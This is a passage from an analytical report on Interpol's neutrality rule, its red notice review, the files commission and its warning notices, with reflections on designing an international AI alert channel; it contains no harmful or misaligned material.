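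Its last paragraph has had less attention but may matter more for warnings. It allows Interpol to circulate technical information, even from politically motivated cases, if a bureau's purpose is prevention. Interpol can therefore send every member a description of a new kind of bomb, even when it could not send them a notice for the bomber. It could circulate a purely technical AI alert on the same basis.

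INTERPOL's *Interim guidance to the General Secretariat* (2004) says that the Secretariat had handled cases of crimes committed for a terrorist group but had treated cases of mere membership as barred. The 2004 resolution approved cooperation on membership charges. The Secretariat now asks whether the group is terrorist and whether the suspect had an "active and meaningful" link with it.

The more countries consider a group terrorist, the less a suspect needs to have done for Interpol to accept a request. Travelling to join Islamic State is enough, though the Secretariat refused one request that asserted membership without describing any acts. If only some countries or regions consider a group terrorist, recruiting for it or funding its attacks may count, but singing two songs at a rally supporting it does not. If hardly any country except the requesting one considers it terrorist, the suspect's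 own acts must be serious crimes.

This scale lets Interpol rely on the United Nations and other international bodies to decide who is a terrorist, instead of deciding for itself. Any bias in those bodies' decisions therefore carries over to Interpol's.

### War crimes and the right to protest

For decades Interpol's reading of Article 3 also kept it out of the search for Nazi war criminals, an uncomfortable result given the Commission's own past. This changed after the UN Security Council created a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In INTERPOL's *Application of Article 3 of the Constitution* (1994), the General Assembly endorsed a report that opened Interpol's channels to cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The report also dropped a 1984 rule that had put politicians' official acts beyond Interpol's reach, so that the predominance test would apply to politicians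 as it did to anyone else.

Member states then began to use these charges against one another. Interpol's *Co-operation with new requests concerning genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes* (2010) cites doubtful requests and "the proliferation of disputes between member countries". The Assembly responded with a special procedure. International tribunals may still send requests, and so may countries pursuing their own citizens. But if a country seeks a citizen of another member on such a charge, the General Secretariat informs that member, which has thirty days to protest. If it protests in time, Interpol will not process the request.

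In one example from the handbook, a country sought several foreign soldiers for homicide and for crimes committed during an armed conflict. The lawyers put the homicide charge under Article 3 because it arose from a military attack. They classed the second charge as a war crime, the soldiers' government protested, and Interpol recorded nothing.

This in effect gives the accused person's government a veto in the cases where that government is most likely to share the blame. A victim could fairly object that the procedure protects Interpol better than it protects anyone else. Interpol's own list of the rule's purposes partly supports this objection, since it puts safeguarding Interpol's neutrality first and protecting individuals from persecution third. A country can still ask for extradition directly, and a tribunal can still use Interpol, but many atrocities never reach a tribunal.

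For other crimes, a protest is only one of the seven factors. One country sought five foreigners for wildlife smuggling, including a senior official in another country's agriculture ministry. The official's government had protested over an arrest in the same case, but the Secretariat accepted the request because the charges rested on a widely ratified treaty and the protest seemed unlikely to cause a major political crisis. The second reason is worrying because it could reward governments for protesting more loudly. Disagreements that persist can go to a formal disputes procedure.

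Shortly before a presidential election in one country, another country requested green notices, which are warnings, about the first country's politicians and their associates. The requesting country had also sent a green diffusion and left the first country off the list of recipients. A protest over this succeeded, and the Secretariat called the matter political.

A refusal to extradite does not cancel a request. Under the 1984 resolution, other bureaus learn of the refusal through a note added to the notice and can decide for themselves how much weight to give it. This practice would be useful in any warning system whose members disagree.

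### Do rivals stay because of the rule?

The main argument for Article 3 is that enemies can share a police network only if it stays out of their disputes. The handbook describes one refusal that was probably as sensitive as any Interpol has faced. A country sought red notices for another country's president, foreign minister and military leaders over an attack that killed one of its own senior military figures. The description fits Iran's requests after an American drone strike killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. The Secretariat called the matter a political dispute between states and declined. Iran and the United States are both still members, which is hard to imagine if Interpol had asked police worldwide to arrest an American president.

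The Heritage Foundation's *Necessary Reforms Can Keep Interpol Working in the U.S. Interest* makes the argument from the American right. It discusses Interpol's refusal to act over a controversial internet video and warns that treating political or religious disputes as crimes would "destroy the organization". The FBI's departure in 1950, after a case in which the Commission had apparently ignored its own statutes, also supports the argument.

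But neutrality has not been enough to bring rivals in. The Soviet Union joined only in 1990, 34 years after the constitution took effect, when the Cold War was almost over. Some of Interpol's main democratic funders tried to have Russia suspended in 2022, as Red Notice Monitor recalls, so they evidently thought neutrality had limits. The rule probably helps to hold Interpol together, but members also need the network to get their own fugitives back, and the history doesn't show how much the rule contributes.

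The neutrality rule also prevents Interpol from doing much about crimes that one member officially blames on another. One country sought several people for hacking intended to undermine its elections. The Secretariat refused the request because the country's officials had said publicly that another state sponsored the intrusions. It could refuse a request about an AI-assisted attack for the same reason.

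Two cases about smuggled dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, show that a requesting country's official statements can affect whether Interpol accepts its request. In the first, officials spoke of keeping sensitive technology from their country's adversaries but did not directly accuse the importing state, and Interpol accepted the request. In the second, a press release tied the smuggling to a regional balance of power, and officials linked it to the importing country's nuclear programme. The Secretariat refused that request.

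### Political cases in ordinary clothes

The main objection to the rule is that a government that wants an exile back can evade it by alleging fraud, bribery or terrorism without mentioning politics. Interpol's membership rules do not keep such governments out. The Heritage Foundation points out that membership requires neither democracy nor respect for the rule of law in practice.

INTERPOL accepts that charges "may not necessarily reflect the true nature of the offence", and its lawyers catch political cases disguised as ordinary crimes. One country requested a red notice for the head of a city district, who was accused of taking large bribes several years earlier. He openly opposed the ruling party, an international organisation had commented on the political side of the case, and the authorities had opened four criminal cases against him after he refused to resign. The Secretariat decided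 that these political factors outweighed the alleged bribes. It also refused to help a government that accused the manager of an institution of financing terrorism after a failed coup, because the government described no terrorist activity by the organisation beyond its alleged role in the coup.

Interpol published notices for other disguised requests before recognizing what they were. In one case, the notices were for several people who had helped to forge passports and marriage certificates. The lawyers later found that the forgeries were meant to let two of them enter an interfaith marriage, which the requesting country forbade. Interpol deleted the data, but until then police in any member country could have acted on the notices.

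Governments may also learn from the lawyers' questions what to write. One bureau sought a man for murdering a police officer, but its summary of the facts described leaflets calling for constitutional change. The Secretariat invited the bureau to send the diffusion again without the political allegations. In another case, a former president had used an emergency decree to award a contract without a tender. The Secretariat asked for more information, the bureau answered that he had personally profited from a contract inflated by several million dollars, and Interpol published the red notice. The answer may well have been true, but a bureau that knows it needs to allege personal gain can do so whether or not there was any, and Interpol's lawyers have no power to examine the bank accounts.

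Interpol's reviewers have some defences. They can compare a request with earlier ones from the same country, consider that country's record and refuse vague accusations. The handbook is also a step forward. The International Bar Association's *2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice* calls the updated guidance "much-needed", but also notes that the files commission, which hears complaints from people named in the files, is neither a court nor an investigative body.

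Interpol and its critics both argue from examples that are hard to verify. Interpol's examples are anonymous, and its critics rely heavily on accounts from wanted people themselves. *Strengthening respect for human rights, strengthening INTERPOL*, a report by the campaign group Fair Trials, says that the group checked its case studies as well as it could but cannot certify all the information in them.

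The test seems to work best when the politics are easy to see. Interpol refused Bosnia and Herzegovina's request against the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik, a case discussed in Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL and Politically Motivated Red Notices* (2026). Interpol's lawyers could have learned who Dodik was from a newspaper. The factors that protect a famous dissident, such as status, context and foreign protests, help only if somebody has noticed the case. They don't protect an unknown accountant who once gave money to an opposition party and whose government now alleges tax fraud.

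An AI channel that copied Article 3 would inherit this weakness, because a false alarm about a rival's laboratory could look as routine and technical as a false charge of tax fraud. But its reviewers could sometimes test the reported software flaw or model themselves, which might give them an advantage over Interpol's lawyers, who cannot reconstruct a bribe allegedly paid abroad eight years ago.

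## The red notice and the two bodies that check it

A government that alleges tax fraud against a little-known accountant abroad will usually ask Interpol for a red notice. Two bodies can stop this. The review task force, a unit of the General Secretariat, checks the request before Interpol publishes the notice. The files commission hears complaints from people who believe that Interpol holds data on them. Interpol published 15,548 red notices in 2024, a record at the time, according to Red Notice Monitor, a website edited by the lawyers Ben Keith and Rhys Davies.

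### What a red notice asks for

INTERPOL's data rules (2024) define a red notice as a request to find a wanted person and secure their "detention, arrest or restriction of movement" for extradition or a similar lawful step. Police in the country that finds the person must immediately tell the requesting bureau and the General Secretariat, then act as their own law and treaties permit. Within those limits, they can choose to arrest the person provisionally, monitor them or stop them from leaving the country.

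This is why the same notice can have different effects in different countries. Police in the United States cannot arrest someone on a red notice alone and need a warrant from an American judge. Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan at an airport because of a red notice.

Keith and Davies want every country to state in its legislation and police instructions that a red notice does not establish guilt or order extradition. They also want each country to name a domestic legal basis for any arrest that follows from Interpol data, according to Tatlow. These changes would need no vote at Interpol, but the governments that most readily hold foreigners for one another have the least reason to make them. In Hong Kong in December 2026, delegates endorsed a "unified global framework for fugitive apprehension", Media OutReach Newswire reports. Such a resolution may make police practice more alike, but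 it cannot by itself change the law of arrest in 196 countries.

### From a national warrant to a request

Suppose a prosecutor in Santiago accuses a pension-fund manager of embezzlement and believes he has left Chile. The prosecutor first needs a valid arrest warrant or a judicial decision with the same effect. A judge usually issues it, but another official may do so if the country's law provides for an appeal to a judge.

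Before writing to Interpol's headquarters in Lyon, Chile's bureau must consult the officials who handle extradition and obtain their assurance that Chile will request the manager's extradition if another country arrests him. In principle, this requirement stops a government from using a red notice just to make an exile's travel difficult.

The request has to identify the manager well enough that police don't arrest somebody else. The bureau can give his full name, sex and year of birth, together with a physical description, fingerprints, a DNA profile or the details of an identity document. A good photograph with some extra information, such as an alias, will also do. The bureau must then describe the case:

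- a short, clear summary of what he allegedly did, with the time and place
- the charges and the laws that cover them
- the maximum penalty or, if a court has already convicted him, the sentence
- a reference to the warrant or judicial decision.

The list does not include evidence. The bureau has to send a copy of the warrant only "whenever possible", so the General Secretariat can approve a notice without having seen the warrant, let alone the pension fund's accounts. Interpol leaves the evidence for extradition judges to examine, but the manager may already be in a cell by the time a judge does so.

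### The seriousness test and the penalty thresholds

The alleged offence must be a "serious ordinary-law crime". The data rules exclude offences concerning family or private matters and offences that raise controversial questions of behaviour or culture, which presumably include adultery. They also exclude breaches of administrative rules and offences arising from private disputes, unless the conduct furthered a serious crime or may be linked to organised crime. The General Secretariat keeps a longer list of excluded offences and shares it with the bureaus.

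There is also a penalty threshold. If a country wants to put someone on trial, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison. If it wants someone to serve a sentence, at least six months of it must remain. The fund manager faces up to five years, so his case qualifies.

These thresholds keep out petty offences, but they do little to stop a determined government, because the requesting country's own law sets the maximum penalty. If its parliament makes "spreading false news" punishable by up to three years in prison, a request to arrest a critic abroad on that charge will pass this test, though it could still fail under the neutrality rule.

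Interpol also asks whether a request is of interest for international police cooperation. This excludes very few requests, since a cross-border element is ordinarily enough (Zivla, 2026). The General Secretariat can publish a notice for an offence that would otherwise be too minor if, after consulting the bureau, it considers publication particularly important. When a request lists several offences, only one has to meet the seriousness and penalty tests. The others can appear on the notice too if they otherwise comply with Interpol's rules.

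### The review task force

Interpol created the task force in 2016 and staffed it with lawyers, police officers and operations specialists. INTERPOL's *Notices and Diffusions Task Force (NDTF) Factsheet* (2023) describes how they work. Software first flags requests that may break the rules. The staff also consider the political situation, such as a recent change of power in the requesting country or a quarrel between two members. They check Interpol's files and outside sources for signs of trouble, such as another country having given the person asylum.

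If something looks doubtful, the task force can question the requesting bureau or others. For example, if Spain had refused to extradite the fund manager a year earlier, the task force could ask the Spanish bureau why. This is probably its most useful power, because a Spanish judge may already have examined evidence that nobody in Lyon will see.

The number of requests limits how often the staff can do this. The 15,548 notices issued in 2024 average about 43 a day, on top of the requests that failed and all the wanted-person diffusions. Most files presumably get only the first screening, so a request that looks routine has a good chance of passing.

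When a request merely lacks information, the General Secretariat can propose something less drastic, such as a diffusion or a blue notice, which is used to collect information about a person. When a request breaks Article 3, or Article 2 on human rights, Interpol allows no further cooperation on it through its channels. The refusal does not affect the criminal case in the requesting country.

All the bureaus learn of an approved notice on the day of publication and can look it up in the database. The requesting bureau cannot hide the notice from particular members, although it could with a diffusion.

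### Diffusions that arrive before the check

Other countries cannot see a red notice until the task force has approved it, but recipients of a wanted-person diffusion get it at once by email. The email warns that the diffusion is subject to legal review and that the General Secretariat has not authorised it. Recipients cannot find the diffusion in Interpol's databases until the task force approves it. The factsheet dates from June 2023, but Red Notice Monitor describes the same practice in its account of the 2024 figures, and the data rules still let bureaus circulate diffusions themselves.

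A border officer who scans the fund manager's passport would therefore not see an unapproved diffusion, but a duty officer who reads the email could still alert the airport. A cautious police force will wait to hear from Interpol's headquarters in Lyon, while one that is in a hurry or friendly with the requesting country may act sooner.

If the task force then rejects the diffusion, the General Secretariat tells every recipient and asks them to update their national databases. Interpol depends on the recipients to do this.

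The conditions for a diffusion are also looser. It has to satisfy the constitution and the general conditions for recording data, but not the red notice's penalty thresholds. Under the data rules, a bureau should use a diffusion when its request "does not justify or does not qualify for" a notice. This makes sense because police often have urgent but minor business with a neighbouring country, but it also gives a weak request a legitimate route to the same police forces.

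A government can avoid even this late check by sending an ordinary message over I-24/7. Members exchanged more than 28 million free-text messages a year by 2021, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026). In 2024 the General Assembly restricted the General Secretariat's access to messages on which it is not copied. In 2025 it placed similar limits on the files commission, which may now look at such messages only if it learns of a possible violation or a recipient gives permission. Bromund and colleagues conclude that this traffic is "effectively free from oversight".

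Two of the three authors represent people who want Interpol to delete their data, but their reading of the change is convincing. Police forces can fairly expect their correspondence to stay private, and the neutrality rule still covers what they write. But enforcement now depends mainly on recipients reporting abuse, and an officer willing to arrest an exile for a friendly government is unlikely to report the request.

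Requests for notices of the other colours, including those that carry warnings, appear in the database immediately, with a note that the review is incomplete. An AI channel could usefully copy that label for its fastest alerts. A hospital that reads an unchecked report of a software flaw can prepare a fix and wait for confirmation, and it loses little if the report is wrong. An unchecked diffusion can do harm that can't be undone, such as putting someone in jail for a month.

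### How a notice ends

A red notice should end when it has served its purpose, normally because the person is back in the requesting country. The requesting bureau must also withdraw it if the case no longer meets the conditions or if the country has lost interest. A bureau that is unsure can suspend a notice for up to six months, giving its reasons.

The General Secretariat must cancel a notice when the conditions for it no longer hold, or when the bureau that requested it gets the information it needs and fails to act. If Spain reports that the fund manager is living in Madrid and Chile never asks for his extradition, Chile must give reasonable grounds for not asking or the notice will be cancelled. This is a sensible rule against governments that would rather keep an exile trapped abroad than try him in court, but it works only after another country has found the person and told Interpol.

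Each record has a retention period, and Interpol's staff are supposed to review published notices regularly. Since 2018 the task force has also been reviewing old red notices and wanted-person diffusions, including those that predate it. It can hide the data while it investigates a doubt about them.

When Interpol deletes red notices, it alerts all members every 24 hours, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis. This meets half of the fifth requirement for an AI alert, because news of the withdrawal reaches everyone who could have seen the original. The other half is harder to meet because a country may have copied the name into its own watch list years before, and Interpol cannot remove it from there.

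### What the refusal figures measure

The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 red notices and wanted-person diffusions in 2024, up 54 per cent from 1,598 in 2023. Interpol has released a breakdown for four colours, with notices and diffusions counted together:

| Colour | Article 2 (human rights) | Article 3 (neutrality) | Other reasons | Total | Article 3 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 111 | 194 | 2,157 | 2,462 | 7.9% |
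| Blue | 8 | 15 | 223 | 246 | 6.1% |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 105 | 109 | 0% |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 0% |

Only about one in thirteen of the failed red cases failed under the neutrality rule. Interpol says that a decision may have more than one legal basis, yet the three columns add up exactly to the total. Either its staff put each case in a single column, or the total counts some cases twice and slightly fewer than 2,462 requests failed.

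"Other reasons" accounted for nearly 88 per cent of the red total. Nyman Gibson Miralis explains that these include cases where the requesting country did not cooperate or the request did not meet the necessary criteria. Red Notice Monitor mentions incomplete paperwork and offences that are not serious enough, and worries that the category may conceal political misuse.

That worry is plausible. Suppose the task force suspects that a fraud charge is political and asks the bureau for details. If the bureau never answers, the staff can refuse the request for lack of information, without accusing a member government of persecution. This protects the person as well as a refusal on political grounds would, but it is counted under "other reasons". Many of the 2,157 cases were no doubt ordinary clerical failures, but the published figures give no way to tell them apart from suspected political cases.

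The figure of 194 is therefore not the number of political requests in 2024. Calculating Interpol's refusal rate would require the number of requests it received. Dividing 2,462 by the 15,548 published notices gives about one in six, but that is not the refusal rate, because the 2,462 includes diffusions and cancellations of notices from earlier years, while the 15,548 covers only new red notices.

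The worst gap is that a disguised request which fools the task force is counted among the 15,548 instead of the refusals. Changes in the number of refusals are also ambiguous. A rise, for example, could mean that governments are abusing the system more, that the reviewers have become stricter, or that they have cleared a backlog of old notices.

The figures also exclude deletions that the files commission ordered. Red Notice Monitor points out that the commission processed 2,411 cases in 2024, close to the task force's 2,462. The match looks more like a coincidence than what Red Notice Monitor calls remarkable evidence of consistent problems before and after publication. The task force's figure counts requests that failed, whereas the commission's caseload also includes people who only want to know whether Interpol has a file on them.

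The breakdown omits orange and purple notices, the ones closest to an AI alert, so outsiders cannot tell how often Interpol rejects a warning about a thing or a technique, or why.

### The files commission and its deadlines

Interpol founded the predecessor of its files commission in 1984, and that body considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026). In 2024 the commission received 2,586 admissible requests, a record, up from 975 in 2017. If the 2,411 cases it processed that year were also admissible requests, its backlog grew by 175.

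The seven members of the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files sit in two chambers. One supervises and advises on Interpol's use of personal data. The other, the Requests Chamber, decides individual cases. Its decisions bind Interpol, so the General Secretariat must delete data when the chamber orders it to, but they do not bind the country that issued the warrant.

The chamber has four months to decide a request for access to data and nine months to decide a request to delete it. It has often missed both deadlines, partly because the General Secretariat, which has to tell the commission what the files contain, can be slow to answer. In some cases in 2024 the secretariat took up to six months, according to the commission's chair, Teresa McHenry, whom Bromund and colleagues cite. A six-month wait exceeds the deadline for access requests and leaves only three months to decide a deletion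 request.

In November 2025 the General Assembly gave the General Secretariat 45 days to say whether it holds data on an applicant. Bromund and colleagues welcome this limit but object to another change made at the same time. If the General Secretariat is reviewing the data itself, the Requests Chamber must now wait for the result, and the chamber can extend its deadline because of the wait. The General Secretariat's review has no clear, enforceable deadline.

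They give the example of someone in detention on an old red notice that the task force has never fully reviewed. The applicant faces extradition within days and needs the commission to block the notice immediately. The commission's statute lets it order such provisional measures "at any time during the proceedings", which seems to let it act at once. But the new rule can also be read to mean that the commission must wait until the task force finishes its review. The commission can largely settle the matter by choosing the reading that lets it act at once, and what it does in its first urgent case under the new rule will matter more than the rule's wording.

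This power to suspend a notice before ruling on it would be essential for AI alerts. A false alarm about a company's model could drive away its customers within a week, and a ruling in the company's favour nine months later would be of little use.

Other changes in 2025 let the commission dismiss a request for "serious abuse of its proceedings" and report well-founded suspicions of such abuse to the General Secretariat, which may refer them to national police. Interpol presumably wants to deter forged documents. Bromund and colleagues object that the text does not distinguish an abusive complaint from a merely unfounded one. A refugee with a weak file might well hesitate to complain if the matter could be passed to the police. The commission can also now report to Interpol when applicants are intimidated, though the statute specifies no penalty for the intimidation.

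### How often complaints succeed

Red Notice Monitor reports that "many" of the 2,411 cases led to the deletion of notices but doesn't give the share. Even an exact success rate might overstate the odds for the average person named in a notice, because people with good lawyers and strong cases are more likely to complain.

The reasoning behind the decisions is also hard to study. The commission has released 65 anonymised extracts since 2017, according to the barrister Alex Tinsley, who built an app for searching them. That is about seven a year, while the commission now receives more than 2,500 requests annually. Its statistics can also be late. Red Notice Monitor (2025) noted that the report for 2024 was still unavailable when the General Assembly closed in November 2025.

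Bromund, Grossman and Magri report in *Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files Acknowledges and Addresses Delays* (2026) that the commission has acknowledged its delays and changed some procedures. Its statute is still under review, and the Interpol committee in charge, the Committee on the Processing of Data, asked civil society for contributions in July 2026 (INTERPOL, *Call for contributions from Civil Society*, 2026). Earlier, the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), a body of defence lawyers, had echoed Secretary General Urquiza's call for "robust systems to ensure that INTERPOL's channels are never misused" in *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026). It asked for reform on delays, disclosure and requests from people who fear a notice that Interpol has not yet published.

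Such consultations do not always decide the outcome. Interpol also consulted the public before the 2025 changes, but the provision the Assembly adopted on waiting for the General Secretariat differed significantly from the version Interpol had consulted on.

### The 2026 election

All seven seats on the commission become vacant on 11 March 2027, and INTERPOL scheduled the election for its Hong Kong session, from 30 November to 3 December 2026. Red Notice Monitor's *The CCF elections* (2026) lists 20 eligible candidates from 17 countries, including Ukraine, India, Turkey and the United States. Five sitting members, including McHenry, stood again. Media OutReach Newswire's summary of the session covers the main resolutions but does not mention the election.

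The statute requires the members to have a mix of expertise, including data protection, police cooperation, criminal law and human rights. New members serve five years and re-elected members serve three, so that their terms do not all end together again. Red Notice Monitor expects the human rights members to matter most in political cases, and thinks the members' willingness to question a case file that appears to be in order will improve fairness more than any rule change.

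Governments nominate candidates for the commission, the Executive Committee decides who is eligible, and the General Assembly votes. States therefore choose the people who review their requests. The expertise rules make it harder to fill the seats with loyal officials, but a large group of governments that wanted a timid commission could probably still get one within the rules. An AI channel might reduce this risk by letting scientific academies or an outside court nominate some of the members.

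### Secrecy and repeat offenders

Charlie Magri, who co-wrote the articles on the commission and used to work for Interpol, told Tatlow that the most important reform would be to publish red notice statistics for each country. Without them, nobody outside Interpol can tell whether a few governments account for most of the bad requests. An Interpol spokesperson replied that the data rules do not allow it to publish such figures.

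This answer is legally weak because the members write those rules and amended them in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and because the number of notices a country requests contains no information about any individual. The files commission already names some of the countries whose notices it has removed, according to Red Notice Monitor.

Critics also complain that governments can misuse the system repeatedly without consequences. Interpol does have penalties, which it calls corrective measures. It can check everything that a bureau sends more closely, or suspend some or all of the bureau's rights, including the right to request notices. The Executive Committee must approve long suspensions. Interpol says in its factsheet that it has applied such measures to various bureaus since 2012, but it doesn't name the bureaus.

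The spokesperson defended this silence by saying that confidentiality encourages the country concerned to cooperate and avoids "potential politicization", and that police still need that country's help against organised crime. The argument has some merit. Governments would certainly use a public list of offenders against one another, and a police force that loses its red notices has a strong reason to improve even if the loss isn't made public.

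Grossman blames the slowness on too little money or too low a priority for the staff who check for abuse. Interpol's general reply is that it reviews every request carefully and looks at a case again when new information arrives. Both may be true, since a careful review takes longer when there are too few people to do it.

The case for secrecy is weakest when someone has to rely on the notice. A judge who must decide quickly whether to detain a person would want to know if Interpol had suspended the requesting bureau the year before for sending political cases, but there is no public record of such suspensions.

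## Orange and purple notices: warnings about threats and methods

A red notice is a request for police to hold someone. Orange notices, which warn of serious and imminent threats, and purple notices, which describe criminal methods, are usually only requests to look out for something. INTERPOL gives the example of a purple notice that Kenya requested in 2025 after an arrest for ant smuggling that April. A customs officer in another country who had never thought of ants as contraband would then have a reason to inspect a box of insects more closely.

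Interpol published 43 orange notices and 68 purple ones in 2024, together fewer than one in 200 of that year's notices. Since 2011 it has usually published between 29 and 56 orange notices a year, though only 17 in 2023. Purple notices have fallen by more than half from a peak of 165 in 2017. Red notices also fell between 2018 and 2021, but have since risen to new highs. According to Bromund's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects*, Interpol published 27,525 notices in 2025, of which 19,568 were red, leaving fewer than 8,000 for all other colours combined.

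Warnings may be rare because the countries that request them gain little. A country that requests a red notice hopes to get its fugitive back, but a purple notice mainly helps other countries, since the requesting country's police already know the method. Governments would have the same weak incentive to send AI alerts. The low volume does have an advantage, because a national bureau that receives an orange notice about once every eight days can realistically read every one.

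### The conditions in Articles 92 and 93

Article 92 of INTERPOL's *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2023) sets different conditions for a purple notice depending on whether police are still investigating. If the investigation is over, police must know the method in detail, and it must be complex or differ from known methods for similar crimes. The aim must be to stop criminals from repeating the method. The request must also contain enough detail for other forces to take precautions and to match the method with their own unsolved cases.

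If the investigation is still open, the offences must be serious and must point to a specific method, object or device, again with enough detail to allow matches. A police force can therefore warn others before it has solved a case, but it needs to have a case, because Article 92 covers methods that offenders use.

Article 93 requires the threat in an orange notice to be imminent and likely to cause serious damage to property or injury to people. For an object, an event or a method, a national law-enforcement authority must have assessed the threat as imminent. The authority does not need to have found a crime, which leaves some room for a warning about an AI system that nobody has yet misused. The neutrality rule and the other general conditions still apply. A laboratory or health ministry that spots the danger first must persuade the police to endorse its assessment.

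Either a national police force or an international entity may assess a person for an orange notice, and the assessment can rest on earlier convictions or "other reasonable grounds". Article 93 does not specify how strong the evidence for the assessment must be. Every orange notice must contain enough data for the warning to be relevant.

A national bureau or an international entity can request an orange or a purple notice. The General Secretariat can also publish one on its own initiative, which it cannot do with a red notice. It must first get consent from whoever supplied the data, check that the notice will not interfere with a pending request, and confirm that no bureau has already requested a similar one. Because Article 93 still applies, the Secretariat can declare an object an imminent threat only if at least one national police force has already reached that conclusion.

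The Secretariat must refuse to publish a notice of any colour if publication could prejudice the interests of Interpol or its members. This rule could protect a country from a false alarm about its exports, but a government could also invoke it to suppress an accurate warning. The rule includes no guidance on how to weigh one member's embarrassment against the safety of the others.

Bureaus that receive a notice must forward it to all the relevant national authorities as soon as possible. For an orange notice, those authorities then take "appropriate measures" under their own law. When the threat is no longer imminent, the Secretariat can replace the orange notice with another kind after consulting the requesting bureau. An AI channel should probably copy this replacement procedure, which lets Interpol signal less urgency without withdrawing the information.

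### The scam centres, 2022 to 2025

Interpol's warnings about scam centres are its best-documented use of both orange and purple notices. The centres are compounds where criminals hold people who answered false job advertisements and force them to defraud strangers online. The dates below come from INTERPOL's *Crime Trend Update* (2025) and, for the resolution, INTERPOL (2025).

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
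|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | An operation in Asia finds 15 men and women in a Cambodian scam centre | – |
| June 2022 | Purple notice | 3 months |
| June 2023 | Orange notice | 12 months |
| October 2023 | First Interpol operation aimed specifically at scam centres | 4 months |
| October 2024 | Operation against human trafficking in 116 countries and territories | 12 months |
| November 2025 | General Assembly resolution | 13 months |

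Interpol described the method to all its members in a purple notice only three months after the first operation, but criminals had already been using it for years. Reports of the centres had begun to emerge in 2021, and police have since traced individual cases back to 2015.

The purple notice was titled "Social media recruitment for forced labour in Southeast Asia". INTERPOL's *Focus*, an article on human trafficking, describes how recruiters advertised jobs, and when the applicants arrived in Cambodia, gangs took their passports, locked them up and made them send scam messages. With this information, a border officer may decide to question a young man before he boards a flight to Phnom Penh for a vaguely described call-centre job. Police who raid a compound can recognise that a foreigner they find at a keyboard may be a victim as well as a fraudster.

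In June 2023, INTERPOL (2023) warned that the centres had spread from Cambodia to Laos and Myanmar and then to at least four more Asian countries, with signs of the same method in West Africa. Most of the early captives spoke Chinese, but gangs were now bringing in people from South America, East Africa and Western Europe. The centres were reportedly using ChatGPT and similar models. Interpol asked police, charities, financial intelligence units and companies to exchange more information. This was sensible, but it gave officers on duty very little guidance on what to do immediately.

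It is also hard to see how a crime that had already trapped tens of thousands of people was "imminent". Interpol seems to have used orange to show that the problem was serious and global, which is understandable because no other colour conveys the same seriousness for a criminal trend. But if orange can mean either a parcel bomb in the post or a two-year-old trend, recipients cannot tell from the colour how fast they need to act. An AI channel would do better to state a danger's urgency and severity separately.

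Inquirer's *Human trafficking now a ‘global threat’* reports that the Philippine immigration commissioner, Norman Tansingco, cited the orange notice when he called for more cooperation between government and business. In early 2024, during another Interpol operation, police in Namibia broke up a centre where 88 young people had to commit fraud. They seized 163 computers and 350 mobile phones and sent the data to Interpol for analysis.

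The 116-country operation, Liberterra II, is weaker evidence than it first appears. Interpol later described it as targeting "trafficking-fuelled fraud" and credited it with more than 2,500 arrests. But the annual report for 2024 presents it as an operation against human trafficking and migrant smuggling in general, with 2,517 arrests and 3,222 potential victims rescued. Interpol's article also mentions fruit and vegetable farms and organ harvesting among its targets. Officers did find dozens of cases of forced fraud, including an industrial-scale centre in the Philippines. However, the operation grew out of an initiative that involved 47 countries in 2021, before Interpol had issued either warning.

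South Korea proposed the resolution that the General Assembly adopted in Marrakesh in November 2025, 41 months after the purple notice. The resolution recommended real-time sharing of intelligence, joint operations, action against the gangs' money, and campaigns to warn young people and job seekers. Interpol had already asked members to share more intelligence in the orange notice, and the request presumably needed repeating because too few had acted on it. The most useful new recommendation was probably for standard emergency procedures to find captives, free them and bring them home, since warning an embassy that its citizens are locked in a compound does not settle who will get them out.

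### The vaccine alert of December 2020

The COVID-19 vaccine alert was closer to what most people would expect from an imminent-threat warning. Interpol issued the orange notice to its 194 members on 2 December 2020, according to Reuters' *Criminal organisations to target Covid vaccines, Interpol warns countries* (2020), just as Britain became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine. Interpol said at the time that the notice covered the faking, theft and illegal advertising of COVID-19 and flu vaccines, and included examples of people who had already sold or administered fakes.

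Pharmaceutical companies supplied information that no police force had, including pictures of the genuine vaccines and details of the authorised shipping methods. An inspector who had never seen the new vaccine could compare a suspicious vial with a photograph of the real one. Interpol's data rules allow a notice to combine material from several sources if each source agrees and recipients can see who supplied what. An AI alert would often depend on a company for information in the same way.

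Three months later, in "Fake COVID vaccine distribution network dismantled after INTERPOL alert", INTERPOL (2021) reported that South African police had found about 2,400 fake doses in a warehouse in Germiston, near Johannesburg, and arrested four people. It said the arrests in South Africa and China "came just weeks after" the orange notice.

In South Africa, however, the raid came before the orange notice. Colonel Brenda Muridili of the South African police dated the raid to 19 November 2020, according to TimesLIVE's *Police release details of fake Covid-19 vaccine bust at Gauteng warehouse* (2021). That was 13 days before the alert. The Institute for Security Studies' *Fake COVID-19 vaccines seized in SA just the start for Africa* also puts the notice days after the raid. The police had acted on information that people were smuggling, storing and distributing vaccines, so the notice cannot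 have caused this seizure.

On 23 December, 34 days after the raid, Interpol published a purple notice about the seizure, according to The Citizen's *Interpol notes fake Covid-19 vaccine bust in SA*. The fake doses had apparently come from China, and sellers had advertised them on the messaging service WeChat. Police elsewhere could use this information, although a month is a long delay for a product already on sale.

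The Chinese case might fit Interpol's account better. Police there arrested some 80 suspects and seized more than 3,000 fake vaccines, but Interpol gave no date for the raid. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Public Security described a targeted police campaign against vaccine crime but did not credit the notice.

### Notices about crimes committed with AI

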